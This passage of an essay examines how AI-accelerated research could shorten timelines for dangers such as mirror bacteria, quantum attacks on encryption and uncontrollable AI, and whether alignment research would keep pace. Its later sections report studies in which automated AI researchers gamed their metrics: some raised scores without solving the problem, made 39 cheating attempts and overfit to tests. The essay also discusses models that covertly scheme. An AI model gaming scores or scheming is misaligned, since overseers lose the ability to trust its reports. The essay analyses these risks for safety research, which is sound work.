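Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and amoebae that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

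Nobody can make a mirror organism yet. Chemists cannot produce mirror versions of all the necessary parts, and nobody has started up even an ordinary bacterium from nonliving ingredients. Two of the scientists behind the warning write in Think Global Health that both could happen within 10 to 30 years. Experts at a January 2025 roundtable reached some consensus that mirror organisms are "at least decades" away, but did not rule out breakthroughs that would shorten the wait, according to notes published as the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates ten years or more, and adds that focused effort might shorten that. The geneticist George Church thinks it might happen within a couple of years, according to James Smith, who directs a fund that supports discussion of these risks.

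These people may partly be answering different questions. Some are estimating when mirror bacteria would become possible as a by-product of other research, and others when a determined team could build them. Smith told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, and that such spending could bring the date much closer. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports a higher estimate from the scientists' own technical report, which says a team would need resources like those of the Human Genome Project to succeed within a decade. That project took about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. According to an article in Think Global Health, no scientist is known to still have the long-term goal of creating mirror life. The baseline date therefore depends heavily on whether anyone tries to create mirror bacteria.

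Smith also said that the usual range of 10 to 30 years does not really allow for AI that could speed up the work. None of these sources offers a corrected figure. At a US workshop in September 2025, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants said it was an open technical question which breakthroughs might shorten the time.

The formula gives a rough idea of how an estimate might change. If all the work becomes ten times faster after three years, an estimate of 10 to 30 years becomes 3.7 to 5.7 years. If 30% of the work stays at today's pace, the estimate becomes 5.6 to 13 years, and if 70% does, it becomes 8.1 to 22.7 years. In the last case, the estimate would remain about as uncertain as it is now.

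Nobody has measured the share of slow work, but it seems to be large. One research group took nearly four years to synthesise a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. In 2016 the same group began work on a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, and it was still years from finishing when it described the effort. AI could suggest better ways to make these molecules, but someone would still have to make and test them. AI might help more with the other unsolved problem, understanding how to turn a collection of molecules into a living cell, though any theory would still need experiments to confirm it.

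The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington thinks the alarm over mirror life comes much too early. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. That objection is much weaker if research is about to become ten times faster, since 30 years could shrink to less than six. Ellington also doubts that mirror bacteria would survive in competition with ordinary ones, and faster research does not weaken that objection.

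### Atomically precise manufacturing

The same problem is worse for atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects molecule by molecule and might make new kinds of weapon possible. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it, or when, if ever, it might arrive. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still found that older, speculative papers often dominated the literature and took too little account of recent advances and practical limits.

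The most specific forecast comes from Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. He guessed a 4–5% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 but emphasised that his guess was unstable, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. A page on a play-money prediction market, *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*, cites his estimate of 1–2% for a world without transformative AI. At face value, the possibility of such AI makes the technology about three times as likely by 2040. Hardly anyone else has published figures for the same danger with and without AI, but both numbers are one person's guesses.

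The market's probability was 59%, more than ten times Snodin's figure. Only a handful of people had traded on it, so the number is weak evidence about the technology, even though it looks precise.

For this technology, it makes more sense to ask first whether *N* is finite. If chemistry rules out such machines, research won't produce them at any speed. If they are possible but need a long series of discoveries, they are among the distant dangers, which a speed-up would bring forward the most. Automated research might at least settle which is true much earlier than human researchers would.

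### Where baseline dates come from

Most of the dates for mirror bacteria come from asking specialists. Other dates come from comparing the task with a finished project, such as the Human Genome Project, or from extending a measured trend, as with cyber attacks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is trying to improve on general impressions by breaking the route to mirror life into scientific milestones and asking forecasters about them. Some of these milestones will be reached or missed within a few years, so people can check the forecasts long before anyone makes a mirror bacterium.

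Each method has a weakness that more data would not easily fix. Specialists know which problems they have to solve but have no special knowledge of how long an unprecedented discovery takes. A past project is a good guide only if the new one is similar. The Human Genome Project began with slow but working methods, whereas nobody knows how to start up a cell. Trends can change within months, as the cyber estimates did.

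The dates also depend on policy. RAND's first two questions to forecasters were about whether research funders and governments would restrict or oversee mirror biology by the end of 2030. If they do, the capability will probably come later, so a forecast of when it arrives is partly a forecast of how people will respond to the warning.

A less obvious error is to count AI's help twice. An expert who says in 2026 that something is 15 years away may already be assuming some help from AI, in which case dividing those 15 years by a speed-up factor counts that help again. Smith's remark suggests that most specialists on mirror life have not allowed for help from AI, but people who run surveys rarely ask about this. They could easily ask for two dates, one assuming that AI stays at its present level and one without that assumption.

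If AI speeds up research a lot, planners have less need to know exactly when a danger would arrive without the speed-up. When research goes ten times faster, estimates of 10 and 30 years become one and three years. The difference is then only two years, the length of a single project for most governments. Planners would learn more by watching for the start of the speed-up and finding out how much slow laboratory work remains than by asking experts to refine their original estimates. If the speed-up is small, the arrival date still depends almost entirely on the original estimate.

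### First use and wide access

For dangers from terrorists or criminals, the date when many people can use a capability matters more than the arrival date, when the first person can use it. The two dates may be months or generations apart. More than 80 years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make.

The gap can be much shorter for software. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run these *open-weight* models and remove their safeguards. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. If the lag were the same for cyber attacks, and the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, the best open-weight model could complete tasks about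 two thirds as long as the leading model could. But Epoch's estimate covers general ability across many tests, and the lag for any particular skill could be longer or shorter.

The cost of running AI models also falls quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, released in late 2022, fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years. If prices keep falling tenfold a year, an attack that costs a million dollars in computing now will cost a thousand dollars in three years, so criminals who cannot afford it now could soon do so.

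If research went ten times faster, a model three months behind the leading one would be missing two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Whoever has the leading model might use that advantage to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. But defenders would still have only three months to make the repairs, and an organisation that takes a year to update its computers would be exposed for the remaining nine months.

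The ability to make pathogens and mirror bacteria would spread more slowly at first, because a model cannot supply equipment, materials or practised hands. The trial by Hong and colleagues measured this barrier, and in mid-2025 it still stopped nearly all participants. But the barrier might fall suddenly once someone has done the hardest part. According to an article in Think Global Health, after the first mirror bacterium exists, even one designed to survive only in a laboratory, a person with moderate training in molecular biology could remove its built-in safeguards. Most of the time available to protect against mirror bacteria therefore comes before anyone makes the first one.

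## Preparation that takes years whatever the pace of research

A protective measure helps only if it can be put in place before the danger arrives. Cryptographers have planned around a version of this rule for more than a decade, because they know unusually well which encryption a large quantum computer would break and how long replacing it would take.

Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers, medical records and government messages relies on mathematical problems that today's computers would take too long to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to process information, could solve them. As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet built one large enough. Organisations can protect themselves by switching to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that should be hard for quantum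 computers too.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, describes the timing with three numbers. Information must stay secret for *x* years, an organisation needs *y* years to switch to the new encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old kind is *z* years away. The secrets are safe only if

*x* + *y* < *z*.

The sum includes *x* because an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them once there is a quantum computer that can break the encryption. A message sent on the last day of the old encryption has to stay secret for *x* more years, so the organisation has to finish switching at least *x* years before that computer arrives.

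Suppose an organisation's secrets must stay safe for 5 years, switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes 8, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 15 years away. The first two add up to 13 years, leaving two to spare. If faster research brings the computer forward to 9 years away, the organisation is four years short, even if it starts switching at once. Secrets it sent with the old encryption in the last four years of the switch would still need protection when attackers became able to read them.

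Where stored messages don't matter, *x* is zero and the inequality says only that an organisation is too late if switching will take longer than the time left before the computer arrives. Mosca writes that it is already too late if the computer is 10 years away and an organisation needs 11 years to switch.

The American deadlines have recently moved. In 2022 the government set 2035 as its target for replacing vulnerable encryption. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to act sooner, which brought the timetable forward by four to five years, according to The Hacker News (2026). The agencies' most important systems need new methods of agreeing secret keys by the end of 2030 and new digital signatures by the end of 2031. Other systems have until 2035, and national security systems follow separate rules. The European Union's roadmap also sets 2030 as the deadline for critical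 infrastructure, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*

In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the White House budget director, Vought (2026), tells agencies that a quantum computer able to break today's encryption may arrive in the coming decade. Suppose it arrived in mid-2036, ten years after his memorandum. A system that switched to the new encryption at the end of 2030 would have kept its earlier messages secret for at least five and a half years, but one that switched at the end of 2035 might have kept some secret for only six months. Neither switch would be soon enough for a medical record that has to stay private for 25 years. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called even the 2031 deadline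 "way too late", citing the messages that adversaries are already collecting.

The deadlines are also tight compared with past transitions. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, found that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so a transition at that speed would end between 2034 and 2044, but the 2030 deadline allows just over six years. Much of the time is spent waiting for suppliers, because an agency cannot upgrade until software libraries, security hardware and digital certificates all support the new methods. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) adds that the updated products then have to work with everybody else's.

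Meanwhile, the time to prepare may be getting shorter. Google has set itself a target of 2029. Its policy analyst Eugenia Lostri told congressional staff in November 2026 that theoretical advances could drastically reduce the size of the quantum computer needed, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. Her explanation doesn't involve AI, so ordinary research can apparently take years off the time to prepare, and any speed-up from automated research would shorten it further.

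### Laws and treaties

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan, were to start applying in August 2026. Six days before they were due to start, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. The last of these duties will now start more than seven years after the Act was proposed. If research had been ten times faster throughout that period, it would have made more than 70 years of progress at today's pace.

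A smaller legislature can act sooner. Illinois adopted an AI audit law in 2026, but the audits start only in 2028. First, somebody has to write the detailed rules, and auditors have to learn how to examine a kind of company that hardly anyone has audited.

Treaties usually take longer still. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, write that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to design and put into practice. Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Governments did not agree on stronger inspection powers until 1997, six years after inspectors discovered the extent of a secret weapons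 programme that Iraq had run while it was a member of the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the usual example of a fast treaty. Formal talks opened in December 1986, governments signed in September 1987, and the protocol came into force in January 1989, just over two years after the talks began. For a safety measure, though, the date that matters is when the dangerous activity stops, and that came much later. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about the chemicals responsible, known as CFCs, in 1974. Rich countries stopped producing nearly all CFCs only in 1996, 22 years after the warning, and developing countries had until 2010.

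Preparing decision-makers also takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if humans stay in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know, and that politicians and company heads usually hold their posts for years. A minister who first hears about mirror bacteria during a crisis has to learn the subject while deciding what to do. Replacing that minister with someone better informed could take months or longer.

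### Viruses and vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the design of a vaccine. The United States authorised it on 18 December, just over eleven months after the sequence came out. The previous record for developing a new vaccine, against mumps, was about four years.

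Testing and manufacture took nearly all of the eleven months. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and the final trial began in July with some 30,000 people. The researchers then had to wait until enough participants had caught the disease to show whether the vaccine worked. The regulator reviewed the application in less than three weeks. If AI had made both the design and the review instant, the vaccine would have arrived about three weeks sooner. That could save many lives in a pandemic, but the vaccine would still have taken more than ten months.

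After regulators authorised the vaccines, factories still had to make billions of doses, often with scarce ingredients, and health services had to keep them cold, transport them and inject them. A year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Chan and colleagues base their contrast between viruses and vaccines on *Exploring the offense-defense balance of biology*, a 2025 study by Aveggio, Patel and colleagues at the research institute RAND that looks for general asymmetries between attack and defence. An attacker also has physical work to do, such as obtaining materials and growing the virus, and the trial with novices suggests that this work can be hard. But the attacker has to do it only once and on a small scale, because the virus then spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to repeat their physical work for every person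 they want to protect.

If one infected person starts an outbreak and the number of infections doubles every three days, 33 doublings take 99 days and lead to 8.6 billion infections, more than the number of people on Earth. Real outbreaks slow down well before that, as people stay at home or become immune. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments have adopted a target of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if they met that target, a virus that spread this fast could do most of its damage before the vaccines were ready, unless something else slowed it down.

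The asymmetry is weaker for protection that does not depend on knowing the virus. Masks, air filters and ventilation work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has designed yet. They still have to be manufactured and installed, but governments can pay for that work before an outbreak.

### How distant a danger has to be

These lead times can be turned into a test. Let *L* be the lead time of a protective measure that somebody starts today. As before, the danger is *N* years away at today's pace, and research speeds up by a factor *s* after *d* years. If the measure takes longer than *d* years, it is ready in time only if

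*N* ≥ *d* + *s*(*L* − *d*).

The table assumes a tenfold speed-up that starts in four years.

| Preparation | Lead time in years | How many years away the danger must be at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine, from genetic sequence to US authorisation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Montreal Protocol, from first talks to entry into force | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the last high-risk duties | 7.3 | 37 |
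| Change of encryption, fastest in NIST's range | 10 | 64 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from Irish proposal to entry into force | 11.4 | 78 |
| End of CFC production in rich countries, from first warning | 21.5 | 179 |

Preparation that takes less than four years would be finished before the speed-up began. For each additional year it takes, the danger would have to be ten years further away at today's pace of research for the preparation to finish in time. A law that took as long as the EU's would come too late for mirror bacteria even if they were 30 years away at today's pace, the upper end of the usual estimate.

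A smaller speed-up would leave much more time to prepare. If slow laboratory work limited the overall speed-up to a factor of 2.7, as it does when 30% of the work cannot go any faster, the same law would be in time for any danger that was at least 13 years away without the speed-up. So a government that needs a fixed number of years to prepare might still be in time for a danger that requires long experiments, but too late for one that AI can reach mainly by computation.

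### Rules that come too early or too late

Legal scholars use the term *pacing problem* for technology changing faster than the law that governs it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for example, contained no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators were still negotiating the Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they had to add rules for such models.

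Governments can't easily legislate earlier because of a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. While a technology is new, a government can still change its course easily but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. Once the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and customers rely on it, so changing course is slow and expensive. Bostrom and colleagues describe similar dangers during a fast transition to highly capable AI, when governments might rush through bad rules or find that good ones no longer fit the circumstances.

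There is usually a period between understanding a technology's harms and becoming dependent on it, when people know enough to write sensible rules and can still enforce them. If it takes five years to understand the harms and 15 years for society to become dependent, there are ten years in which to act. If dependence came ten times sooner, after a year and a half, while understanding still took five years, there would be no such period. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly. If adoption stays slow, people may learn about the harms before they become dependent on the technology, however quickly inventors work.

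The late stage is different for weapons, because a government may lose control of the technology even if no one depends on it. Once a developer has published the parameters of an AI model that can design pathogens, no law can recall every copy.

Mirror bacteria are easier to regulate early than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. Scientists have already described the likely harm in some detail, and no industry depends on creating such organisms, so relatively little would be lost by restricting that work. Badly drawn restrictions could, for example, block harmless research on mirror molecules. Governments could correct that later, but it may be impossible to remove a bacterium that has spread through the soil.

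The Montreal Protocol offers a partial way around the dilemma. Governments were able to start before they knew everything because they had agreed in advance on how to change the rules. The first version only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, but it included regular scientific reviews and a procedure for tightening the limits on listed chemicals without a new round of ratification. Governments used that procedure in 1990 and 1992 to move to a complete phase-out, as the evidence grew and industry found substitutes.

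### Emergencies and help from AI

An obvious objection to these figures is that the institutions were not hurrying. If people saw a catastrophe coming, they might do in months what normally takes years. The COVID-19 vaccines show that this is possible. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

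Legislators can also hurry. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It did not end one of the most disputed results, the mass collection of Americans' telephone records, until 2015, almost 14 years later. A hurried law on AI could contain similar mistakes, and there might be less time to correct them.

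Rushing also carries technical risks. Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, warns that a rushed change of encryption will be expensive and disruptive, and will leave security holes. SIKE, an algorithm that NIST considered as a replacement, had been under public review for years when two Belgian researchers broke it in 2022. Techzine reports that they did it in 62 minutes, without a quantum computer. A government that had cut the review short could have moved its secrets to a method weaker than the old one.

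Writing the rules faster would save almost no time in the official response to the quantum threat, because carrying them out takes far longer. President Trump signed his order on 22 June 2026, and Vought issued detailed instructions two days later, giving agencies 120 days to produce a plan. Carrying out the most urgent part of that plan will take until the end of 2030, if the agencies meet the deadline.

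Governments also tend to hurry only after something has gone wrong. At the same November briefing, Ari Schwartz, who manages cybersecurity services at the law firm Venable, said that policymakers often pay for better security after an incident, which would be too late for messages that an adversary has already copied. MeriTalk reports that he offered preparations for the year 2000 as a better model. Programmers corrected software that stored years as two digits before most failures could happen. But that danger had an exact date, so nobody could argue that it might be 20 years away. Dates for engineered pathogens or mirror bacteria are much less certain.

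AI might shorten lead times even without an emergency. It could draft laws, compare thousands of comments on a proposed rule, or look for terms that every party to a treaty could accept. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, suggests that AI negotiators could exchange secret information, reach an agreement, and then erase everything except the agreed terms. Governments could then reach some deals that now fail because neither side is willing to reveal what it would accept. AI could also help check that countries were keeping their promises, and the difficulty of checking has often been a reason for not making agreements. But the paper says that superintelligent AI would not necessarily speed up new treaties and institutions by very much.

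The formal talks on the Montreal Protocol took about nine and a half months. Even if AI had cut them to a day, rich countries would still have needed more than eight years to ratify the agreement, strengthen it and stop producing CFCs. Most of that time went on changing factories and products. AI might have shortened this stage by finding substitute chemicals sooner, which could have mattered more than speeding up the talks.

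Encryption is a more hopeful case, because much of the work is digital. Vought tells agencies to use automated tools to find where they use vulnerable encryption, since searching by hand is often inadequate. AI systems that write most of their developers' code could presumably also help rewrite old government software. But some equipment cannot run the new methods, and agencies will have to replace it or switch it off. If AI halved the eight-year switch in the earlier example, the organisation would need 5 + 4 = 9 years, exactly the time it has.

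Governments also have to be able to use the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that purchasing and confidentiality rules kept British and American civil servants in sensitive areas from easily using the most powerful models available to the public. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to bring AI into policy work now, and writing emergency plans for several kinds of rapid AI progress. Both would take time, and an official who first used an AI adviser in a crisis would have little basis for knowing when to trust it.

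The fast cases also relied on slow work done earlier. Moderna could settle on a design in two days because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and learning how to make vaccines from messenger RNA, which carries genetic instructions into cells. Without that research, the vaccine would almost certainly have taken longer than eleven months, while the virus kept spreading. Similarly, diplomats could agree on the Montreal Protocol within a year because they already had a general ozone convention from 1985 and more than a decade of research to draw on.

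## Whether safety research would speed up as well

Preparing for a danger partly means doing research. Before a developer can make an AI system trustworthy, or a factory can produce a vaccine, somebody has to work out how. If AI speeds up research of every kind, it speeds up this research too. Ten years of work on a weapon might fit into one year, but so would ten years of work on the defence, and whichever was due first would still come first. On this view, the time available for safety work should be measured by how much safety research people and machines finish before the danger arrives, not by the calendar, and an equal speed-up leaves that amount unchanged.

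The strongest objection to the argument is that safety research would speed up as well. This could be true even if every claim about how fast research could go is correct. The objection has the most force for dangers from AI itself, where much of the missing protection is *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Like other AI research, this work happens mostly on computers, so AI could speed it up too. The objection is weakest where research is only the first step, as with vaccines.

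### Two streams at different speeds

Suppose an AI system that could escape human control is 20 years of research away at today's pace, and a reliable way of controlling it is 15 years away. Without a speed-up, safety research finishes five years early. Now suppose that after two years AI makes the dangerous research ten times faster. The table shows how many years of work, measured at today's pace, remain for each kind of research if safety research becomes ten, five or two times faster at the same moment.

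| Calendar years from now | Dangerous research left | Safety research left (10 times faster) | Safety research left (5 times faster) | Safety research left (2 times faster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 18 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9.4 |

The dangerous system arrives after 3.8 years in every case. If safety research also goes ten times faster, it finishes after 3.3 years. It still comes first, but its lead has shrunk from five years to six months, which leaves little time to put the method to use. If safety research goes only five times faster, it loses its five-year lead in one calendar year. When the system arrives, safety research still has work left that would take four years at today's pace, and it finishes almost ten months later. At twice today's pace, it finishes 4.7 years after the system arrives.

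As before, let *N* be the distance of the danger in years at today's pace and *d* the time until the speed-up starts. Let *M* be the years of safety research needed, *s*₁ the speed-up factor for dangerous research and *s*₂ the factor for safety research. If both speed-ups start together, safety research finishes in time when

*s*₂ / *s*₁ ≥ (*M* − *d*) / (*N* − *d*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 13/18, so safety research has to speed up at least 72% as much as dangerous research. This is true whether dangerous research becomes ten or a hundred times faster. Which stream finishes first therefore depends on the ratio between the two speed-ups, and the objection is correct that the overall pace doesn't decide it.

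Safety research could easily lose about half of a tenfold speed-up. If 10% of the work consists of people checking results at today's speed, safety research becomes only 5.3 times faster overall, even when AI makes everything else ten times faster. The tenfold speed-up could also reach safety research later than dangerous research. If it comes a year later, because people don't yet trust the AI systems' results, safety research finishes after 4.2 years, about five months too late.

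The objection holds only if safety research gets enough of the new labour and computing power, people can check its results quickly, enough of its steps can run in parallel, and AI becomes useful for safety before it becomes dangerous.

### Who gets the automated researchers

Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. AI then adds the equivalent of 100,000 more, and the company assigns 1% of them to safety. Safety effort grows 11-fold, from 100 to 1,100, while effort on everything else grows 111-fold, from 900 to 99,900. Both would grow equally if the company assigned 10% of the AI labour to safety.

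A company could provide that tenth, or much more, because automated researchers can change subject without years of retraining. But it could also use the same chips to improve its products, and a company with close competitors has a strong reason to do so. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists a shortage of time, computing power and staff among the most serious ways automated safety research could fail, and admits he has no clever answer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a government running such a project prepare detailed plans for using automated researchers on safety.

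It is also unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as their colleagues do, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that companies measure the two groups' gains separately, by testing AI systems on each group's research tasks and surveying staff.

### What automated safety researchers have done

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from two studies connected with a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on a miniature version of a problem that people will face if they have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. A weak language model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. Ideally, the stronger model ends up as good as if it had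 learned from correct answers. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (best − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's score and "best" is the stronger model's score after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean the stronger model scored 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean it scored 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a task that involved judging which chat replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

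This is a large improvement on one problem, but it didn't carry over reliably to others. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming tasks, and one failed on programming. When they applied one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance, though they suspect they applied it badly. The agents could also check their scores as often as they liked, so the 0.97 may partly reflect fitting to the test. Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted. They conclude that the main difficulty is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success.

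The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten failures that a deployed AI system might plausibly show, including deception, leaking private information and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model, and pursued whatever raised its scores on three to five tests. Training took about half an hour per method, so the agents could try roughly 150 methods for each failure in up to 48 hours. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

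For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could improve their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If chance typically moves a score by two points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about five points better than it is.

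Chen and colleagues instead see the result as a case for dividing the work. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods at about $4 an hour, and people would refine what the agents found. The evidence is mixed on how much agents need people to tell them where to look. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, with 30 runs of each. But in the earlier study, giving each agent a different broad direction led to faster progress and a higher final score.

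Some of the safety gains may have come with losses in the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged those abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by running the same method again to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

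A smaller trial more closely resembled how a company might use automated researchers on its next model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best version it produced scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that score, so the result probably overstates how well it did.

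Another version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). That title fits the evidence better, because the agents succeeded on failures that already had good tests.

### Research that is hard to grade

Many research questions have no such tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in credits and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.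 They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of results from small tests, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. When AI reviewers told them the papers were not good enough, they mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half their credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

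Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. One prediction has already proved too pessimistic. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't resolve.

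An agent that cannot do open-ended research cannot do it for a weapons project or a capabilities team either, so this study alone doesn't show that safety research would fall behind. Whether it would depends on how much of each kind of research is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score. If capabilities research consists mostly of improving known scores and safety research does not, the same AI systems would speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

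Carlsmith gives a reason to expect such a difference. He divides research into three kinds by how people judge the results. Work that tries to raise a number is the easiest to judge, and capabilities research contains a lot of it. Normal science, in which experiments or proofs show whether a claim is right, is harder. Conceptual research is the hardest, since people can judge it only by thinking about it, as in philosophy. Much alignment research is normal science, but some is conceptual, such as deciding whether a method that controls today's systems would also control far more capable ones. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

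*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2026), argues that automated safety research could mislead people badly even if the AIs doing it are not trying to sabotage it. A developer can directly measure whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, but it cannot safely test a very capable system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. It has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what they imply. Training also rewards the AIs for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but in alignment a company might discover its mistake only after it had put a dangerous system to use.

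Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its next model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues aims of its own. Ten research papers then each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But they might all rest on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and the papers are worthless in that case, the probability of scheming is

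0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

about fifty times higher. AI researchers would produce many more papers than people do, and copies of the same model would probably share blind spots, so this kind of error could become both larger and harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. One is to train AI systems on research that people can judge and hope that their skill carries over to research that people can't. The other is to break a difficult judgement into easier parts. Neither yet deals with evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

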